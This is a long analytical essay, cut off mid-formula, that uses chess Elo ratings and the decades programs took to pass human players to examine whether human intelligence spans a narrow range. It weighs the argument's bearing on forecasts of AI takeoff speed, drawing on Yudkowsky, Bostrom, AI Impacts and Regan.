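# Human chess ratings and the claim that human intelligence spans a narrow range

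## The claim that human intelligence spans a narrow range

The narrow-range claim holds that the least and the most intelligent humans lie close together on the scale of possible minds, however far apart they look to one another. Writers on artificial intelligence use it to argue that a machine which reaches the level of a dull person will soon pass the most brilliant one. Its best-known statement is in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared a "village idiot", meaning someone at the bottom of the ordinary human range, with Albert Einstein.

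Chess looks like a counterexample to the claim that human intelligence spans a narrow range. Rating bodies compute players' Elo ratings from game results, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their scores against each other. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, by the researcher Katja Grace, human ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion, and programs took roughly forty years to climb most of that range. If the range were narrow, we might expect programs to have crossed it faster. Whether chess contradicts the claim depends on what the claim means, and people have used it to mean at least three things.

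### Yudkowsky's two diagrams

Yudkowsky illustrates his lectures on the intelligence explosion (the idea that machines able to design better machines would start a runaway series of improvements) with two drawings. One is a horizontal line with the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. It shows the scale people use in everyday life, when they deal only with other people. The other has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and the line continues to the right past them.

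He puts the two humans side by side because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them amount to "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain differs much more from the village idiot's than the village idiot's does from Einstein's. But a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so sharing these parts is weak evidence that two brains are similar. The argument needs a finer measure of how much two brain designs differ, which the essay does not supply, though few people would dispute the ordering.

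The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disputed the drawing at the 2006 Singularity Summit, telling Yudkowsky that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky reserved the right-hand side for things like a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet. He attributed the disagreement to having met that idea in science fiction at the age of twelve, and admitted that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy. His more serious evidence is that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over shares of the meat, and that people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

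The two men may not have been disagreeing about the same thing. Hofstadter's remark, as Yudkowsky reports it, concerns Einstein's distance from the village idiot, while the Jupiter Brain concerns how far the line continues past Einstein. Lengthening the line makes every gap on it look smaller without changing any of them, and neither drawing has a unit. In another essay, *Above Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky ranked thinkers in "levels", and a reader asked what had become of the small gap between the village idiot and Einstein. The ranking and the small gap could both be right if the levels measure achievement and the gap measures brain design. In that case, a small difference in design goes with a large difference in achievement, and achievement is what people want to forecast in machines.

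### Later versions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in holding that the village idiot probably differs less from Einstein than Einstein would from a superintelligence. This compares the gap among humans with the space above them, whereas the argument from anatomy compared it with the space below. The essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* combines the two ideas, arguing that human ability is no natural plateau for intelligence and that the village idiot is much further from a mouse than from Einstein.

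In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considered the returns on improving a mind. His example of the top of the human range was the mathematician John von Neumann, whose scientific productivity was well over twice the average, though his brain was apparently nowhere near twice the average size. Yudkowsky thought the more likely explanation was that other factors can raise productivity greatly without much extra brain, rather than that a slightly larger brain brings enormous gains. He also argued that there is visible room for improvement above the human level, and that nobody knows of a reason why building intelligence should become sharply harder just after machines reach that level.

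### Three readings of the claim

These texts support three different propositions:

- Similar brains: the least and the most intelligent humans have brains of nearly the same design.
- Room above: minds far more capable than the best human are possible.
- Fast crossing: AI will take little time to go from the bottom of the human range to the top.

Only the reading that AI will cross the human range quickly is a forecast, and it does not follow from the possibility of minds more intelligent than humans. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses a made-up scale on which Einstein scores 200, an average person 100, the village idiot 60, chimpanzees 30 and rats 10. Suppose that minds can score as high as a million on this scale and that AI gains four points a year. The 140 points between the village idiot and Einstein are then only about one seven-thousandth of the scale, but AI still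 takes 35 years to cross them.

Grace holds this combination of views. In the comments on *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015), a commenter suggested that the similarity of human brains supports the possibility of greatly superhuman AI but does not directly imply anything about how suddenly it would arrive. Grace did not see how the argument supported even the possibility. She agreed that AI far beyond human abilities was likely, but she disagrees about how quickly it would arrive.

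The argument that AI will cross the range of human intelligence quickly because human brains are similar needs a further premise about engineering. It assumes that when two brains differ little in design, turning a machine as able as one into a machine as able as the other takes little work. Grace sets out the argument to reject this premise. She replies that the smartest humans may simply be better copies of a design that everyone shares. Someone who already has the good design can easily repair a bad copy, but the builders of a weak AI have no such design to work from.

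Yudkowsky's point about difficulty does not fill the gap either. Even if difficulty does not rise suddenly at the human level, progress could be steady but slow.

### Speed from feedback

There is another route to a fast crossing, which does without any premise about human brains. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, writes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

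Optimization power is the effort and skill that go into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. The effort comes from the project building the AI, the rest of the world, and the AI itself. As the AI improves, its share grows. The crossover is Bostrom's term for the point at which the AI contributes more than everyone else combined.

In Bostrom's simplest case, recalcitrance is a constant *k* and the AI, with intelligence *I*, supplies all the effort to improve itself. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, and intelligence grows exponentially. His other case starts with a system that doubles in capability every 18 months under a constant outside effort *c*. That pace implies that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, which gives d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. Adding the AI's own effort gives d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. From the crossover, where the AI's effort equals the outside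 effort, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Bostrom offers both cases only as illustrations and notes that physical limits would interrupt the growth.

How quickly an AI crosses the human range depends on where the crossover falls. If it can take over most of its own development while it is still at the village idiot's level, it will cross quickly. If it must first match the best human researchers, people will do most of the development along the way, and the feedback will come too late to shorten the crossing much. But Bostrom expects outside effort to grow once a system shows promise, as money and researchers move towards it. He also lists reasons why recalcitrance might drop near the human level, including the chance to add hardware quickly and to absorb the contents of the internet. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online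 discussion of that chapter, doubted that such easy gains would remain, since developers would probably have used them to reach the human level. Bostrom thinks a fast or medium takeoff is more likely, but that nobody can rule out a slow one.

### Why the crossing time matters

The crossing time determines how long people would live with AI that is useful but not yet superhuman. Grace describes the fast-crossing view as one in which AI would not spend years being "employable but cognitively limited". *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Alexander, 2017) illustrates the two views with hypothetical dates. In one, AI reaches the level of an average person in 2040 and Einstein's in 2050. In the other, it reaches the average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. Ten years would leave time to study the systems, find their faults and write laws. *Two explanations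 for variation in human abilities* (Barnett, 2019) draws the same contrast between ample warning and machines that "swoosh right past", and quotes Bostrom's line "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station" for the second outcome.

The number of competing projects also depends on the speed of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts hours, days or weeks and slow if it lasts many years or decades. In a fast takeoff the first project would almost certainly finish before another began, while in a slow one several would probably be under way at once. Takeoffs of intermediate length are less predictable. In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts one year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and the leading project starts six months before its rival. The leader finishes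 three months before the rival reaches the crossover.

However, AI could cross the human range slowly and still take off quickly. It might take thirty years to get from the village idiot to Einstein, then improve very fast once it takes over its own development. The slow crossing would give people a long warning but would not slow the last stage.

### The chess objection in steps

AI Impacts measures the distance between two levels of intelligence by the difficulty of building machines that reach them. This gives the drawings a unit, and the time machines took to cross the human range can then provide evidence about its width. The mere fact that people differ can't provide that evidence because, as AI Impacts stresses, they might differ widely whether or not intelligence is hard to improve by design.

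AI Impacts presents chess as one case among several and does not lay the argument out formally. Written out, it needs something like these steps:

1. Human chess players range from about 800 to about 2,800 Elo points, and this is a large difference in how well they play.
2. Programs took about forty years to climb most of that range.
3. They took so long because the human range is wide, and not because of something peculiar to the way people built chess programs.
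4. Skill at chess is a fair sample of intelligence, so a wide range in chess points to a wide range in intelligence.
5. Developers of AI in general will not get through a wide range much faster than the developers of chess programs did.
6. Therefore AI will probably take decades to go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's, and the fast-crossing reading is false.

The possibility of Jupiter Brains does not refute this argument, because none of its premises limits how far intelligence can extend above the human level. The similarity of human brains contradicts a premise only if one adds the premise about engineering that Grace rejects.

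The ratings support premise 1, but a rating predicts scores, and whether 2,000 points is "large" in any other sense depends on what a point measures. The forty years in premise 2 cover the climb from 1,300 to 2,800, three quarters of the range. The time needed to cross the human range depends heavily on the starting level. Alexander had once cited Go as evidence that programs cross it quickly, because they went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating one of the world's best in about six months. AI Impacts, counting from beginner level, finds that Go programs took around 25 years to cross most of the human range. Alexander came to find this longer view convincing.

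Someone could dispute premise 3 by arguing that the forty years mainly reflect the growth of computing power, or the small number of people who worked on chess.

Barnett disputes premise 4. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, has played chess for several hours a day since he was five, while Barnett has hardly played at all. The gap between them therefore shows a difference in competence (how well someone performs now), but may show little about learning ability (how much someone gains from a given amount of training). Barnett does not claim that this objection restores the case for a fast crossing of the human range, and calls the implications for takeoff "non-obvious". AI Impacts had already acknowledged that general intelligence might behave differently from skill at particular games, because training may affect it less.

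Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, would reject premise 4 on other grounds, and much of the narrow-range claim with it. They argue that general intelligence is an ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and that any way of weighting these to get a single number is arbitrary. An AI can be superhuman at one task and worse than most people at another. If they are right, chess and driving each have a crossing time, but there is no single date on which AI as a whole passes the village idiot or Einstein.

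AI Impacts is itself cautious about the remaining premise, premise 5. Most of its cases are board games, and it grants that past crossing times are a poorer guide if AI starts to improve itself. Getting better at chess does not make a program better at writing chess programs, so computer chess never had the feedback in Bostrom's equation.

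## What a gap of 2,000 Elo points measures

Arpad Elo's rating system, which most of the chess world adopted in the 1970s, turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score. This is the average number of points per game that one player should take from the other, with a win worth one point and a draw worth half. If player A has the rating *R*a and player B has the rating *R*b, then A's expected score is

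*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*b − *R*a)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, the power of ten is about 0.316, and *E* is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Larger leads work out as follows:

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Ratio of points taken |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 100 to 1 |
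| 2,000 | 0.99999 | 100,000 to 1 |

Every further 400 points in the rating gap multiplies the ratio of the players' expected scores by ten. A beginner rated 800 who played ten games a day against a champion rated 2,800 should therefore score about one point in 27 years.

### Chains of intermediate players

Nobody has played that match, and we would learn little from a short one, because if one player wins every game, no finite gap fits the result. ChessBase's *MinStrength* cites Bobby Fischer's match against Bent Larsen, in which Fischer's performance rating was infinite after one win and still infinite after six. Programmers in the forum thread *Absolute ELO scale* ran into the same problem when a program that moved at random lost all 54 games to a version that looked one move ahead. Their software calculated a rating difference of minus infinity.

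Rating bodies measure a gap this large indirectly, through players in between. The beginner plays people rated 1,000, who play people rated 1,200, and so on up to the champion. Each 200-point step is small enough to measure because the weaker player still scores about a quarter of the points. The ratio of expected scores at each step is 3.16 to 1, and ten such steps multiply to 100,000 to 1.

The multiplication assumes that if A takes ten points for each one of B's, and B takes ten for each one of C's, then A will take a hundred for each one of C's. A commenter in *chess elo of random play*, an online discussion of what rating a player who moves at random would have, describes a game that breaks this rule. Each player draws a number from a bell curve, with a higher average for the better player, and the higher number wins. Suppose the curves are spaced so that each step up the ladder gives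 the better player 76% of the points, as a 200-point Elo lead does. A two-step lead then gives 92%, close to the 91% that Elo's formula gives for 400 points. But a ten-step lead gives odds of more than a trillion to one, while the formula gives 100,000 to 1 for 2,000 points.

Two models that are nearly impossible to tell apart over ordinary rating gaps can differ more than ten-million-fold in the odds they predict over the human range. The real odds might also be shorter than the formula predicts, since a champion may fall ill or blunder away a queen more often than once in 100,000 games. The figure of 100,000 to 1 is extrapolated from smaller rating gaps, for which there are plenty of games.

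### From random moves to the best human

The human range sits between two extremes, a player who moves at random and a player who never errs:

| Player | Rating | Opponents behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 205 to 477 | Programs |
| Beginner | 600 to 800 | Humans |
| Average player | about 1,500 | Humans |
| Master | 2,200 | Humans |
| Grandmaster | 2,500 | Humans |
| Magnus Carlsen at his peak | 2,882 | Humans |
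| Stockfish 19, the best program | 3,905 | Programs |
| Perfect play | perhaps 3,500 to 4,000 | None (an estimate) |

The levels from beginner to grandmaster come from *Restricting range restricts conclusions* (Vaci, Gula and Bilalić, 2014), and Carlsen's peak, reached in May 2014, comes from CNRS News. The average rating depends on who is counted as a player. The international federation, FIDE, at first listed only players above 2,200. It later lowered the threshold, but Vaci and colleagues note that even the weakest players on its list were still average players. The German federation keeps records of all its members, including novices. The average for everyone who knows the rules would presumably be lower still.

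The higher figure for the random mover comes from a tournament of deliberately odd algorithms, cited in *chess elo of random play*. The organiser built the ladder by replacing some of Stockfish's moves with random ones, with a larger share for each weaker version. The lower figure comes from CCRL, a group of volunteers who test chess programs. In June 2018, CCRL rated a random mover called Brutus RND at 205, after 242 losses, 64 draws and no wins. Even 205 may be too high, because the draws came from faulty opponents that repeated the position by accident or failed to finish the game off.

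Both figures also seem too high because some people on chess servers have ratings of 400 to 500. These players know how the pieces move and can see a capture, and one commenter expects that they would easily and consistently beat a random mover. Beginners learn to win with two rooks against a bare king, but another commenter calculated that a random mover with the rooks is about 435 times as likely to lose one as to give checkmate. This evidence suggests that the weakest human players are well above the bottom of the scale.

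### Separate pools and drawn games

Stockfish 19's rating comes from Pohl (2026), on whose 11 November list it is about 1,000 points above Carlsen's peak. It is also above some estimates of the rating for perfect play, which should be impossible, but Stockfish's rating isn't on the human scale. Pohl calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, and says that engines have had no human or realistic Elo numbers since they became superhuman.

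Elo's formula uses only the difference between ratings. Adding 500 points to everyone in a pool would not change any predictions, so someone has to set each pool's level by choosing one member's rating. Pohl sets Stockfish 19 to 3,905 and calculates the other ratings from that. Two pools share a scale only if their members play each other, and the best engines now play almost entirely against other engines.

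The same program can therefore have very different ratings. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 on one list and 3,829 on another, both for variants of chess with altered starting positions. Lists for ordinary chess have differed too. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, reports that the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) rated the latest Stockfish at 3,226, while CCRL rated a version of it above 3,400. Regan considered the TCEC numbers truer to the human scale.

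Draws keep rating differences small at the top. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Even setting aside critics' objections to Stockfish's settings, that is a score of 64 out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. In Go and the Japanese game shogi, where draws are much rarer, *Truth From Zero?* puts the leading programs more than 1,500 points above the best humans, compared with under 700 in chess. Because draws hold down the chess figure, it doesn't show that programs had improved on human play only half as much in chess as in Go.

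To get fewer draws, engine testers start games from openings that favour White, and play each opening twice with the colours switched. Even so, 63.4% of the 27,000 games used for Pohl's list were draws. White won 9,835 and Black won 40. A tester who chose more balanced openings would get more draws and smaller rating gaps between the same programs.

### The rating of perfect play

Chess ratings should have a ceiling, because a player cannot do better than the best move in every position. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, the computer scientist Ed Felten explains how to estimate it without a perfect player. If a player errs on one move in a hundred and her games last fifty moves, she plays at least half of them without an error. Against a perfect opponent, she would score half the points on average in those games. Even if she lost all the others, she would take a quarter of the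 points overall, so a perfect player would be rated at most about 200 Elo points above her.

Regan has estimated the ceiling in more than one way. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, had a chess program judge the moves in games between players of known rating, and calculated how much value the players lost on an average move. The measure is in units of a pawn, scaled down when one side is already far ahead. A straight line fitted the relation between error and rating:

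rating = 3,571 − 15,413 × average error

Setting the error to zero gives a rating of 3,571. But the fit used only players rated between 2,200 and 2,700, so the estimate extrapolates the line nearly 900 points beyond the data.

In 2017 Regan argued from draws instead. He assumed that the champion programs of the time, with a little randomness added to stop opponents from preparing traps, would score at least 10 to 15% against any strategy. A score of 10% corresponds to a gap of about 380 points, and 15% to about 300. Adding these gaps to Stockfish's rating of 3,226 puts the ceiling between 3,500 and 3,600.

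Stronger programs have since raised the estimate. *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (University at Buffalo, 2025), a set of notes from Regan's seminar, suggests that Stockfish 17 could score 25% against any opponent. If so, no player can be more than 200 points above it, which puts the limit in the 3,800s. The notes treat 3,500 to 4,000 as a reasonable range. The Stockfish developers then measured a gain of up to 46 points for version 18, and their announcement of version 19 reports up to 44 more. If these gains can be added together, Stockfish has gained almost half of the 200 points in about two years.

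In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), the editor Frederic Friedel reaches a similar number with a less rigorous argument. He argues that chess is a draw with best play and that a player rated about 4,000 could always get a draw. This is a reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't show why the ceiling should be at 4,000. One of his readers had extrapolated the rising share of draws in engine games and got 3,700 to 3,800.

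Perfect play is also hard to define. A player who never turns a drawn position into a lost one, but chooses blindly among the drawing moves, might seldom beat a strong program, while one who knew the program's weaknesses could set problems for it and score much better. Peter Gerdes raised this objection in the comments on *Truth From Zero?*, and Regan replied that his postulate covers any strategy, including one that aims at the opponent's mistakes. That answers the objection about definition, but the postulate is still a guess about opponents that nobody has built. Gerdes thought the ratings might jump if a player had unlimited computing power. Regan's measurements can't settle this, because he says they lose resolution above 3,100. Other people have extrapolated from draw rates and search depth, and their estimates run as high as 5,200 and 6,900.

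### Is Carlsen nearer to perfection than to the average player?

In an online discussion of the narrow-range claim, one participant argued that the best human chess player is closer to optimal play than to the median player. He or she also put the gap between Carlsen and the median human at "10x - 1000x" the gap between the median human and a dumb one. A second participant agreed that Carlsen's lead over the median was the larger gap but denied that it was close to ten times as large.

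The participants roughly agreed that the weakest human is rated near 0, the median human 1,000 and Carlsen 2,850. The gaps are 1,000 and 1,850 Elo points, so the upper gap is less than twice the lower. The first participant correctly converted these gaps into odds of 316 to 1 for the lower and about 42,000 to 1 for the upper, which is 133 times as high.

The second participant had the better argument, which was for comparing the gaps in Elo points rather than odds. Adding the gap between the weakest player and the median player to the median rating twice gives 3,000, which is above Carlsen's rating. Two copies of the lower gap therefore more than fill the upper gap, even though the upper gap is 133 times as large when measured in odds. Elo points suit a drawing like Yudkowsky's because viewers can add the distances in it, whereas odds combine by multiplication.

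The second participant made an arithmetic error, putting Stockfish 15's rating at about 3,620 but calling its lead over Carlsen "600ish" points, and concluded that the engine was about 13 times better. With Carlsen at 2,850, the lead is 770 points. The formula gives odds of about 84 to 1, so Carlsen should score slightly more than one point in a hundred games. The correction makes the range above the best human look larger, though 770 points is still well short of 1,850.

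Whether Carlsen is closer to perfect play than to the median player depends on the ratings assigned to each. His peak of 2,882 is 1,882 points above a median of 1,000 and 1,382 above an average of 1,500. It is about 720 points below a ceiling of 3,600 and about 1,120 below one of 4,000. The claim that he is closer to perfect play holds for all of these figures. With the average at 1,500, it would fail if perfect play were rated above 4,264, as it is in the highest extrapolations. The participant who made the claim later narrowed it to the best play possible with limited computing resources, which makes it easier to defend.

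### What "wide" means without a unit

Odds and Elo points contain the same information. Felten illustrates this with an invented scale, "ExpElo", which raises a fixed number to the power of the Elo rating. The ratio of two players' ExpElo ratings gives the same prediction as the difference between their Elo ratings, but steady growth in Elo is exponential growth in ExpElo. Felten prefers Elo because it predates the argument about AI and because the US Chess Federation already sorts players into classes 200 points wide. A commenter, Sami Liedes, objected that results only rank players, so any numbers attached to the ranking are arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess.

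Regan's work on errors gives a stronger reason than convention to think that Elo measures the quality of thought, because it measures the quality of the moves, regardless of who won. Between 2,200 and 2,700, equal steps in rating go with roughly equal reductions in average error, so Elo is close to a natural scale in that sense too. But players differ much less in error than in expected results. A player rated 2,700 should score about 18 points for every point a player rated 2,200 scores, yet loses only about a third less value per move (0.057 against 0.088). If the same linear relationship held from 800 to 2,800, a beginner at the bottom of that range would lose about 0.18 per move and a champion at the top about 0.05, a ratio of less than four to one, compared with 100,000 to 1 in results.

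These figures are compatible because a game consists of many moves, and a small advantage on each one accumulates. How much it accumulates depends on the rules. If two players 200 points apart play the best of three games instead of one, ignoring draws, the stronger player's chance of winning rises from 76% to about 85%. That corresponds to a gap of 308 points, although neither player's skill has changed. For the same reason, a 2,000-point gap in chess and a 2,000-point gap in Go imply the same expected results but need not be equal in any other sense.

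The human range in chess covers a large share of the whole scale. Human ratings run from 800 to 2,882, a range of 2,082 points, while the distance from a random mover, rated 205 or 477, to perfect play, rated 3,600, is between 3,100 and 3,400 points. Humans then cover more than 60% of the scale. If perfect play is rated 4,000 and random play −300, a figure one online commenter prefers, they still cover almost half. Yudkowsky's drawing of humanity as a small part of a long line therefore represents chess ability poorly.

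Part of the gap comes from the choice of task. The second participant in the online dispute observed that people tend to pick tasks that some humans find hard and others do well. A mouse, a chimpanzee and a person who has never learned the rules would all score nothing at chess, far below the best humans. On a task like getting through a maze, humans might look much more alike. Chess also has a best move in every position, which limits how much better than Carlsen a player could be. Designing a better computer or proving a theorem may have no comparable limit within reach.

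Equal gaps on the Elo scale represent equal odds of winning, but the formula doesn't make them equal in intelligence or in the work of building a program. They don't even represent equal amounts of human practice. Vaci and colleagues show that German players' ratings rise steeply at first and then more slowly until about age 39. Converting a gap into intelligence would require a measure such as rating points per unit of IQ, and converting it into engineering would require one such as rating points per doubling of computer speed.

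A forecast of how long a chess program will take to cross the human range depends on the pace of engineering progress. A program that gained 50 Elo points a year would need forty years, whether the range is described as 2,000 points wide or as 100,000-fold.

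## Why chess programs took decades to cross the human range

In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program, running on an IBM 704 mainframe, became the first to play complete games of chess on a computer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the program at about 800 Elo, the level of a human beginner. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2006 Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above both Kasparov's record of 2,851 and Magnus Carlsen's later peak of 2,882. By this measure, AI took 49 years to cross the human range.

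*On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts the MIT program MacHack at a rating of around 1,500 in the mid-1960s. *can we solve chess one day* (2010) describes the chess computer Belle as the first machine with a recognized master rating.

| Year | Program | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | About 800 |
| Mid-1960s | MacHack | About 1,500 |
| 1983 | Belle | Master (2,200) |
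| 1997 | Deep Blue | Above 2,700; beat Kasparov |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 |

### Forty years or forty-nine

Some people say programs took forty years to cross the human range because they stop counting at Deep Blue's win. In *ROBOT*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) charted computer chess ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, and in the caption he described computers climbing from the bottom of human play to the top "in forty years". AI Impacts ends its count later, at Rybka, because a program can win a match without having the higher rating.

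Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, also gives "about four decades", but relies on a different chart, by L. Stephen Coles. In *Computer Chess*, published in Dr. Dobb's, Coles found that the best programs had been gaining about 40 points a year, and calculated that they would catch the best human in 1997 at a rating of about 2,820. This was a good forecast, made several years before Deep Blue's win. His trend line is at about 1,340 in 1960, so the four decades leave out most of the climb from beginner to average club player.

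The evidence for the early ratings is weak. Neither Moravec nor Coles gives a source, and AI Impacts could not find a transparent one. The two charts also differ. Coles's line implies a rating of about 1,220 in 1957, 420 points above Moravec's figure, a gap equal to ten years of progress at Coles's rate. His chart also shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, Alan Turing did not publish his chess program until 1951, and a person had to work out its moves by hand, at 15 to 30 minutes each.

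Programs of the 1950s played very few games that could be used to calculate a rating. *a short history of computer chess* describes a program that scientists wrote for a six-by-six board without bishops. It played three games: one against itself, one that it lost to a strong player who started without a queen, and one that it won against a woman who had learned chess a week earlier. No program entered a tournament until 1967, when MacHack drew one game and lost four. If Bernstein's program was an 800 and MacHack a 1,500, programs gained almost 90 points a year over the eight years between them, compared with about 37 a year from then until 2011. It seems more likely that at least one of the two ratings is wrong.

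These errors would not change the crossing time by much. If Bernstein's program played at 400, programs entered the human range about ten years later and crossed it in about 39 years. If it played at 1,220, programs started above the bottom of the range and took 49 years to cross the rest.

### What set the speed

The time chess programs took to cross the human range equals the width of that range divided by their speed of progress. The range from 800 to 2,902 is 2,102 points wide, and programs improved by an average of 43 points a year. A long crossing can result from a wide range or slow progress, so we cannot infer the width from the number of years unless we know what set the speed.

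Go shows how much the growth rate of computing power matters. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the ratings of chess and Go programs with the computing power they used. A tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. But the computing power used by Go programs roughly doubled every year, while that used by chess programs grew by 38% a year. Go programs gained 84 points a year on average, and chess programs gained 37.6. At these rates, a gain of 2,000 points takes about 24 years in Go and 53 in chess.

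Classic chess programs gain slowly from extra computing power because each additional move they look ahead multiplies the number of positions they must score. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means scoring a million. Programs reduce this work by skipping unpromising moves, but *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) cites an estimate that looking one move further ahead still takes a sixfold increase in speed.

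In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who built Belle with Joe Condon, played versions of Belle that searched to different depths against each other to measure how much each extra level of search raised the program's rating. Between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, each extra level added about 200 points. Searching one level deeper took about six times as much computation, which is about 2.6 doublings, so a doubling of speed added about 77 points. Computer speed grew exponentially over the years, but the work needed for each level also grew exponentially with depth, so ratings rose in roughly a straight line.

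Other measurements give different gains per doubling:

| Evidence | Elo points per doubling | Doublings for 2,000 points | Years, at 18 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka, rated near 2,900 | 30 to 60 | 33 to 67 | 50 to 100 |
| Estimate by Deep Blue's designers | 60 | 33 | 50 |
| Programs from 1957 to 2019 | 73 | 27 | 41 |
| Belle, rated 1,400 to 2,000 | 77 | 26 | 39 |
| Stockfish | 99 | 20 | 30 |

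The figure for Rybka comes from Grace's 2013 report, the next two from Thompson and colleagues, and the one for Stockfish from a formula in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Engine developers usually measure such gains by playing a program against versions of itself, which tends to overstate them. The gain per doubling also shrinks as programs improve. Ken Thompson saw it fall above a rating of 2,000, and Coles estimated that an extra level adds up to 250 points for weaker programs but only about 100 above master level.

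Better software also contributed, though people disagree about how much. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess programs' ratings. However, they measure computing power by the number of positions a program examines, so more efficient code counts as more computing power. Newer programs also ran on faster machines, so a correlation over time cannot fully separate the effects of software and hardware. Grace's report attributes about half of the progress to hardware, and comparisons on fixed hardware favour her view. The 2006 version of Rybka is about 200 points weaker than a later version on equivalent machines. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a finding that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. This suggests that with better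 ideas, programmers could have built programs that surpassed the best humans sooner.

With more money, chess programs could also have crossed the human range sooner. Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, examined about 750,000 positions a second when it lost to Kasparov in 1989. Eight years later, Deep Blue examined 200 million. Speed had doubled about eight times, while a doubling every 18 months would have given about five. IBM achieved this by building special chips and using many of them at once. After the match, spending on chess machines fell. The timeline was different on ordinary home computers. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts with a machine rated 1,631 in 1984, a year after Belle had become a master on special hardware, and shows a program for ordinary processors passing the best humans by 2005.

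The number of researchers also matters. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world's best player within ten years. When Coles asked him about this in the 1960s, Simon said he had expected more people to work on the problem, and that his forecast still held if one counted ten years' worth of effort. This was a convenient defence, but Simon was right to distinguish a year of work by a few people from a year of work by thousands.

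*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* suggests another reason programs spent so long in the human range. A program may calculate far better than any human but judge positions far worse, so its overall results fall within the human range. Alexander was still surprised that the average so often lands there. A reader answered a related puzzle well by pointing out that people stage contests between humans and machines only where both sides have a chance, which rules out tasks like compiling spreadsheets. Grace names arithmetic and easy board games as tasks on which machines went from subhuman to superhuman in years rather than decades. Chess may have become the standard example partly because the contest lasted so long.

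### Would a brain gain more from each doubling?

Grace's 2015 essay supports the chess objection, but it also contains a calculation that could undermine it. If the algorithms people think with gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do, an AI using similar algorithms would cross the same 2,000 points faster. She compares the 30 to 60 points that a chess program gains from doubled hardware with about 300 points for a human brain of twice the size. Her estimate for the brain has three steps:

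1. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10% of the average. Increasing something by 10% seven times roughly doubles it, so a brain of twice the average size is about seven standard deviations above average on a logarithmic scale.
2. Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence. Seven standard deviations of brain size therefore predict 7/3 standard deviations of intelligence, which Grace rounds down to two. On an IQ scale, two standard deviations are 30 points.
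3. Jonathan Levitt, a chess grandmaster, guessed in his book *Genius in Chess* that after many years of effort a player's rating tends towards ten times his or her IQ, plus 1,000. An extra 30 points of IQ would then bring 300 Elo points.

Grace calls Levitt's figure unjustified but checks it another way. If the human range of 2,000 points covers about seven standard deviations of chess skill, one standard deviation is about 286 points. If intelligence and chess skill have a correlation of .5, two standard deviations of intelligence then add about 286 points. Grace describes this correlation as intelligence being responsible for half of the variation in performance. But the share of variation explained is usually defined as the square of the correlation, so a correlation of .5 explains only a quarter. Explaining half would take a correlation of about .71, and two standard deviations of intelligence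 would then add about 400 points.

At 300 points per doubling, crossing 2,000 points takes 6.7 doublings. If hardware doubles every 18 months, that takes ten years, compared with 50 to 100 years at the rate Grace uses for chess programs. If this estimate were right, the human range would look much narrower than it does from the progress of classic chess programs.

The estimate depends heavily on the two correlations. Without the rounding, the gain per doubling is

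7 × *b* × *c* × 2,000/7 = 2,000 × *b* × *c*

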